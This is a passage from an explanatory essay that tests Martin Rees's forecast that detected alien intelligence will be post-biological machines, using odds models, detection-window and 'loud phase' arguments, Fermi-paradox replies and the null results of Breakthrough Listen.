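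The machine stage might also give way to something else. Ćirković (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, argued that writers on the subject treat it as final without having asked what could come after it. He speculates that, in a broad class of scenarios, post-biological intelligence will merge back into the living universe until its products are indistinguishable from the natural environment. If he is right, the machine phase is shorter than Rees supposes, and how much that matters depends on how much shorter. In the example, a machine phase of a million years still gives odds of 10 to 1, and the odds become even only at 100,000 years. A search could not tell that later stage from nature, so the later stage could hardly supply the living alien that would prove Rees wrong.

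### If living civilisations last as long

A long-lived biological civilisation is a more direct threat to the forecast than any of these. Let $f_b$ be the fraction of civilisations that stay biological for some much longer time $L_{\text{long}}$, with the other symbols as before. The odds become approximately

$$\frac{N_{\text{machine}}}{N_{\text{bio}}} \approx \frac{f_m\,L_{\text{machine}}}{L_{\text{bio}} + f_b\,L_{\text{long}}}$$

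The table applies this to the 100 civilisations. Each has a biological phase of 1,000 years unless the second column gives a longer one.

| Machine phases of a billion years | Long biological phases | Odds, machine to living |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 10,000 to 1 |
| One | All 100 last a million years | 10 to 1 |
| One | One lasts a billion years | About 1 to 1 |
| One | Ten last a billion years | About 1 to 10 |
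| Ten | One lasts a billion years | About 10 to 1 |

Rees's forecast can hold even if living civilisations are fairly durable. If every one of them lasted a million years, the figure Drake and Sagan favoured, a single machine lineage would still be the more likely detection. The forecast becomes less secure if a few living civilisations last as long as the machines. The short biological phases then hardly affect the odds, which depend on how many civilisations stay biological for that long and how many become long-lived machines. The forecast therefore depends on long-lived biological civilisations being rarer than long-lived machine ones, which is a much stronger assumption than that such machines are possible.

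Rees has not shown that machines will replace or outlast the living beings that build them, and it is not obvious that they will. Dick's principle that societies will raise their intelligence if they can is one reason to expect few to remain as they are. But a species that kept control of its machines could use them to survive. Factories that can maintain themselves for a billion years could presumably maintain a habitat too. Ivliev cites a 1988 argument by Albrecht that humans might become passengers in the conquest of space, in which case it is unclear who should count as the dominant intelligence. One reader of Centauri Dreams thought a lasting partnership between organisms and their machines far more plausible than a civilisation of reasoning machines alone, arguing that much of human intelligence depends on having a body.

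Part of the disagreement is about words. In her 2016 Nautilus essay, Susan Schneider preferred "postbiological" to "artificial" because the line between biological and synthetic minds is not sharp. She would call a brain that became superintelligent through purely biological enhancement postbiological, though many people would not call it an AI. Benner's gene-editing traveller would refute the forecast as Rees words it, but might well confirm it under Schneider's usage. Rees has been less certain about our own descendants than about aliens. In an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he said that humans may design their successors within a few centuries, and that the "key question" was how far those successors would be flesh and blood and how far electronic. Rees extrapolates from Earth alone, so if the question is open here, it is open for other planets too.

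### Whether the machines would feel anything

Schneider accepts the forecast but worries that such machines may not be conscious, in the sense of having felt experiences such as seeing a sunrise or smelling bread. A system might lack these however well it reasons.

She gives three reasons to doubt that such machines would be conscious. The chemical differences between silicon and carbon seem to matter for life and might matter for consciousness too. Engineers may also prefer to avoid conscious machines, because it would be hard to justify sending a robot that can suffer to clean a nuclear reactor or fight a war. Consciousness may also be inefficient for a machine that redesigns itself. In humans, it accompanies new tasks that need slow, focused attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road manages largely without it. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might not need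 such attention.

The argument from efficiency is the weakest of these. It depends on nothing being new to a superintelligence, but a mind meets new problems at the edge of its knowledge, however much it knows. It also extends a link between consciousness and novelty in human brains to machines that may be built quite differently. Schneider's other two points hold up better because their conclusion is only that intelligence does not automatically bring consciousness.

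Her proposed test uses brain implants. If surgeons one day replace parts of the brain involved in attention or working memory with silicon chips, patients might report that they have lost some kind of experience. If silicon chips repeatedly failed and only chips grown from biological neurons succeeded, that would suggest that the material matters. But a report of no loss would be hard to interpret, because a chip that reproduced the old tissue's signals exactly would lead the patient to say the same things whether or not the experience remained.

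In his 2015 Edge essay, Rees wrote that once robots could observe and interpret their surroundings as well as we do, we would have no more reason to "disparage them as zombies" than to think of other people that way. A zombie, to philosophers, is a being that behaves just like a conscious one but has no experience. Rees was treating competent behaviour as sufficient evidence of consciousness, as most of us do with one another. He was less confident by 2023, when he and Livio asked in Scientific American whether consciousness belongs only to "wet, organic brains" or emerges in any sufficiently complex network, and did not choose. They insisted that the answer matters, because a post-human future "would seem rather bleak" if the machines are zombies, but we should welcome it if they are conscious.

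Whether the machines are conscious does not change the odds of detecting them in any way that anyone can calculate. Telescopes detect what machines emit, and the calculation uses the number of machines, their lifetimes and their energy output in the same way whether or not they feel anything. Consciousness might influence what they choose to do, but nobody knows whether that would make detection more or less likely.

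A signal from conscious beings would mean that others in the galaxy have lives that can go well or badly, whereas one from unfeeling machines might be the last trace of such beings. Schneider adds that a conscious machine might recognise the capacity for experience in us and value us for it, while one without experience may have no such reason. Because of this, and because a superior intelligence would be difficult to control, she opposes deliberately sending powerful messages to the stars. Astronomers could not expect the signal to show whether its sender was conscious, because Rees thinks it would more likely be a by-product or malfunction of some machine than a message anyone could decode.

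## Would a search notice the machines, and has it found anything?

A by-product or malfunction would count as a detection even if nobody found a message in it, but astronomers would first have to recognise it as artificial. In Nautilus, Rees gave two reasons why they might not. The first was compression, which removes the predictable parts of a signal, so a well-compressed signal looks like noise. He wrote that an engineer who knew only AM radio might struggle to decode modern wireless traffic. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, credit the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with raising the same worry in 1971. Rees's second reason was that some minds may do nothing we could detect, perhaps living quietly under a planet's ocean. He concluded that we may only ever recognise a "small and atypical fraction" of the intelligence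 in the universe.

The forecast depends on which intelligences astronomers can recognise. If machines are common but nearly all are unrecognisable, the few intelligences astronomers find could be living beings.

Compression matters most for signals that carry a lot of information. A radio signal only about one hertz wide carries very little and stands out sharply. According to *The Case for Technosignatures*, only technology can produce one. Machines that wanted attention could easily send such a signal. Machines that avoid attention or have no interest in it would be harder to detect.

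### How quickly a civilisation outgrows our telescopes

Michael Garrett, who had earlier proposed AI as a great filter, has since offered another explanation for the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argued that civilisations may last a very long time but soon outgrow any technology we can detect. His model starts with a civilisation's technological level $K$, which grows exponentially from a starting level $K_0$ at a rate $\alpha$:

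$$K(t) = K_0\,e^{\alpha t}$$

Our instruments can pick up a civilisation only while its technology lies between two levels. Below $K_{\min}$ its signals are too weak to cross interstellar space. Above $K_{\max}$ it may use physical principles or carriers that we don't know how to observe. The civilisation reaches $K_{\min}$ after a time $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(K_{\min}/K_0)$ and $K_{\max}$ after $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(K_{\max}/K_0)$. Subtracting the first time from the second gives the detection window:

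$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett assumed that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That is about 20 doublings, so the time between the two is always about 20 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth rate $\alpha$ (per year) | Detection window | Garrett's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
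| 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years | Pre-industrial society |
| 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years | Mid-to-late 20th century |
| 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years | Progress assisted by AI |
| 1 year | 0.7 | About 20 years | Self-improving machines |

The assumed ratio has little effect on the length of the window. Raising the ratio from a million to $10^{15}$ makes the window only two and a half times as long, whereas doubling the growth rate halves the window. At Garrett's optimistic rate of one new civilisation a century, and with a 20-year window, the galaxy would have a visible civilisation about a fifth of the time.

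The inputs are rough because Garrett took the two slower doubling times from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge grows, and nobody has a unit for a civilisation's overall technological level. He also pointed to Earth, which went from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak mobile devices in under 50 years. But he cited simulations in which an advanced civilisation could detect the combined leakage from mobile networks and radar, so it isn't clear that Earth's radio emissions have become harder to detect.

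Garrett noted that growth rates would vary across the galaxy, so searches would be biased towards "slow growers", which stay visible for longer. This could count against Rees's forecast. If machine civilisations grow quickly and living ones slowly, the machines may be visible for very little of their long lives, and searches would be more likely to find the living civilisations.

The 100-civilisation example shows how much this could matter. Let $d$ be how noticeable a machine civilisation is in an average year, compared with a living one. The odds then become

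$$\frac{\text{machine detections}}{\text{living detections}} = f_m\,\frac{L_{\text{machine}}}{L_{\text{bio}}}\,d$$

The earlier odds of 10,000 to 1 for the machine assume that $d$ is 1. If machines are a million times less noticeable, the odds become 100 to 1 against. Garrett's shortest window, taken literally, makes a machine civilisation visible for only 20 years out of a billion. The odds are then 5,000 to 1 against, if the living civilisations stay visible throughout.

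A factor of a million is plausible, because a transmitter with a ten-thousandth of the power can be detected from only a hundredth of the distance, and so within a millionth of the volume of space.

However, Garrett's window cannot fully describe a machine phase that lasts a billion years. A technology that doubled every year would improve by a factor of about $10^{301}$ in a thousand years, which is physically absurd. Garrett accepts that growth must stop at physical limits, and he lists other factors that could lengthen the window. A society might keep old infrastructure because replacing it is expensive, or halt a technology for safety. It might leave beacons that run for millennia, or use AI to build better radio beacons instead of abandoning radio. Over a billion years, the machines' visibility would depend almost entirely on what they emitted after their growth levelled off.

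### Traces that last

Any machine that uses energy must get rid of waste heat, so Garrett recommends looking for large structures as well as radio signals. The best-known proposed structure is the Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures much of a star's light and gives off the energy as infrared radiation. Garrett expects such structures to last for millions of years. *The Case for Technosignatures* adds that solar collectors on an airless world might leave a recognisable pattern in its reflected light for hundreds of millions of years.

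Technology can also spread to more places than life can. In the Solar System, only Earth has detectable life, but four planets have potentially detectable technology, because human probes operate at Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Humans sent those probes, so a trace from a lifeless world need not come from a machine civilisation. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, pointed out that SETI's methods cannot tell the two kinds of civilisation apart without further observations, some of them made close to the source.

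Waste heat is much more ambiguous than a narrow radio signal because many natural objects glow in the infrared. Balbi and Grimaldi also cautioned that a working Dyson sphere needs energy for maintenance, so long-lived ones may be rare. They noted that a derelict one could still be detectable after its builders had died out.

Brief traces are also hard to find. Balbi and Ćirković found that traces lasting about 1,000 years are detectable only if nearly every nearby star system has produced one, or if some galaxy-wide process made them appear at the same time as us. Living civilisations with short histories are therefore poor targets too. Fast-growing machines are hard to find in Garrett's model, but their short-lived makers would not be easy to find either.

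A civilisation that is detectable only briefly could still be noticed if it were bright enough. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025) argued that the first civilisation we detect will probably be unusually "loud", and perhaps in a brief or even final phase. Astronomers have often found extreme cases first. The first confirmed planets beyond the Solar System orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 such planets known by December 2025 orbit pulsars. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although fewer than 1 percent of all stars are.

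In Kipping's model, a fraction $\eta$ of all the time that civilisations exist is loud. If $P$ is the power they emit, the ratio of loud detections to quiet ones is roughly

$$\frac{N_{\text{loud}}}{N_{\text{quiet}}} \approx \eta\left(\frac{P_{\text{loud}}}{P_{\text{quiet}}}\right)^{3/2}$$

If every civilisation spends a millionth of its lifetime in a loud phase more than 10,000 times as bright as its quiet phase, searches would detect more loud civilisations than quiet ones. A civilisation that lasts 10,000 years would have to release about 1 percent of its lifetime energy in four days to reach that brightness. Kipping noted that a global nuclear war would be the brightest event humanity could currently produce.

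Detecting a final flash from a living civilisation would refute Rees's forecast, but the model alone doesn't make this likely. Suppose each of the 100 living civilisations has a flash that just meets Kipping's threshold, while the machine shines steadily at the quiet level. The flashes double the chance of detecting a living civilisation, so the odds for the machine fall only from 10,000:1 to 5,000:1. The flashes would threaten the forecast only if they were far brighter, or if the machines were very faint. Machines might also have loud phases.

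### Why the galaxy looks empty

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a technological species would need 1 to 100 million years to spread across the galaxy, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. One early civilisation could therefore have reached every star many times over, but astronomers see no sign that any did.

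In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) had already argued more fully for the quiet machines that Rees and Livio described in *Scientific American*. He compared an "empire-state", which colonises as much space as it can, with a "city-state", which stays compact and makes better use of what it has. The drives to fill every habitat and leave many offspring are products of natural selection, and he saw no reason for them to survive the change to machines. A civilisation spread over many stars would also compute less efficiently, because its parts would take so long to communicate. It would not need to leave home for energy either. Nuclear fusion converts less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravity of the star's remnant could supply at least ten times as much.

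The astronomer Michael Hart objected to explanations of this kind, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) revived his objection under the name "monocultural fallacy". A habit such as staying at home can explain an empty galaxy only if every species keeps to it throughout its history, so a single expansionist lineage would undermine the explanation. The objection is especially strong for machines that can copy themselves. If the copies vary, natural selection will resume and those that spread most will become the most numerous, whatever the first designers intended.

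Gros's *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* argues that the usual form of the Fermi paradox assumes, without support, that a civilisation bent on expansion stays that way for ever. If such civilisations sometimes lose interest, the galaxy could contain a stable population of expanding ones without being full. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that expanding civilisations cannot exist, but it doesn't show that machines in general are quiet.

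Hart's objection weakens Rees's answer to the paradox but helps his forecast. If one machine lineage in 100 is as noticeable as a living civilisation and the rest are silent, the odds in the example are still, on average, 100 to 1 for a machine. If every machine lineage is nearly invisible, Rees has explained the silence, but his forecast is weaker because any intelligence we detect is likely to be alive.

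### Where to look for them

Shostak's advice, as reported in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places* (2010), was to spend at least some search time on young, hot stars and the regions near the centres of galaxies. These places are hostile to life but have plenty of matter and energy. Ćirković and Bradbury recommended nearly the opposite. The number of bits a computer can process with energy $\Delta E$ at temperature $T$ is at most

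$$I_{\max} = \frac{\Delta E}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the computation possible with the same energy. They expected advanced civilisations to move towards the colder outer galaxy, until matter became too scarce. Shostak's machines go where energy is abundant, and theirs go where energy buys the most computation. Nobody knows which would matter more to a machine, so the two proposals together do little to narrow the search.

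Breakthrough Listen, the search that Rees helped launch in 2015, has followed part of Shostak's advice. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes a programme of observations towards the galactic centre, but no survey devoted to young, hot stars. Most of the galaxy's stars lie towards the centre, so a search for living beings would look there too. The project also drew up an Exotica Catalog, meant to include "one of everything" from black holes to very cool dwarf stars, which suits a search that makes few assumptions about where intelligence lives.

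Rees and Livio suggested looking for Dyson spheres and for alien artefacts inside the Solar System. Mogensen (2026) reported in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* that astronomers had found no technological signals from the comet, which came from another star.

### What ten years of listening found

No search had found an alien signal by December 2026. Breakthrough Listen began with a promise of $100 million over ten years, and Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* confirmed in November 2026 that the project had detected no aliens in that time. It continues beyond its initial ten years, is based at the University of Oxford, and uses ten telescopes on four continents.

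Its early surveys at Green Bank covered 692 nearby stars and then 1,327, and it has also searched 97 nearby galaxies. The largest effort uses MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa. Since mid-2022 an automatic system has analysed MeerKAT's data while other astronomers use the telescope for their own work. When MacMahon and Czech wrote, the system had made about 1.2 million usable observations and was adding roughly 29,000 new stars a month from a list of 32 million.

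The best candidate came from the Parkes telescope while it was pointed at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The signal, BLC1, was narrow, drifted in frequency, and was the first to pass all the project's filters. The team then found similar signals in data from other parts of the sky, which meant the source was human interference. In a separate search, astronomers used MeerKAT and the Very Large Array in New Mexico to observe the planet K2-18b for a full orbit. None of the more than 20 million radio detections came from the planet, according to Space Daily's *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (2026).

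These results are most informative about transmitters that resemble ours. The MeerKAT system searches for signals about one hertz wide and observes each target for under five minutes. It could miss a beacon that was silent at the time, and it isn't designed to find broadband leakage or waste heat. A million stars is also only about one in 100,000 of those in the galaxy. The searches are evidence against powerful, continuous narrowband beacons near the stars observed, but they provide little evidence against the quiet machines in deep space that Rees describes.

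The flickering star that opened Rees's Nautilus essay has a natural explanation. KIC 8462852, or Boyajian's star, had dimmed irregularly by as much as 22 percent in data from the Kepler space telescope. By November 2015, Harp, Richards and colleagues, including Shostak, had searched it for radio signals (*Radio SETI Observations of the Anomalous Star KIC 8462852*). Measurements of the star's colour ruled out a giant structure. A solid object would have blocked all colours equally, but the star lost more blue light than red, as happens when fine dust blocks the light. *The KIC 8462852 Light Curve From 2015.75 to 2018.18* (2018) used 19,176 images to rule out any solid body or opaque cloud. Some of the dust grains were only about 0.1 microns across. Starlight would soon blow away grains that small, so the dust must have formed within the previous few months.

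Astronomers still disagree about where the dust comes from. Madurga-Favieres, Strøm and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for a giant companion orbiting Tabby's star*, called broken-up comets or other small bodies the leading explanation. They also found a smooth, symmetric dip of about 1.1 percent in the star's brightness in 2019, which may have been caused by a giant planet or a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass. The object's gravity could be sending the comets towards the star. Their measurement of its mass, about nine times that of Jupiter, is tentative. *The anomalously large transiting planet around Boyajian's star* (2026) proposes that the object is a planet with a ring.
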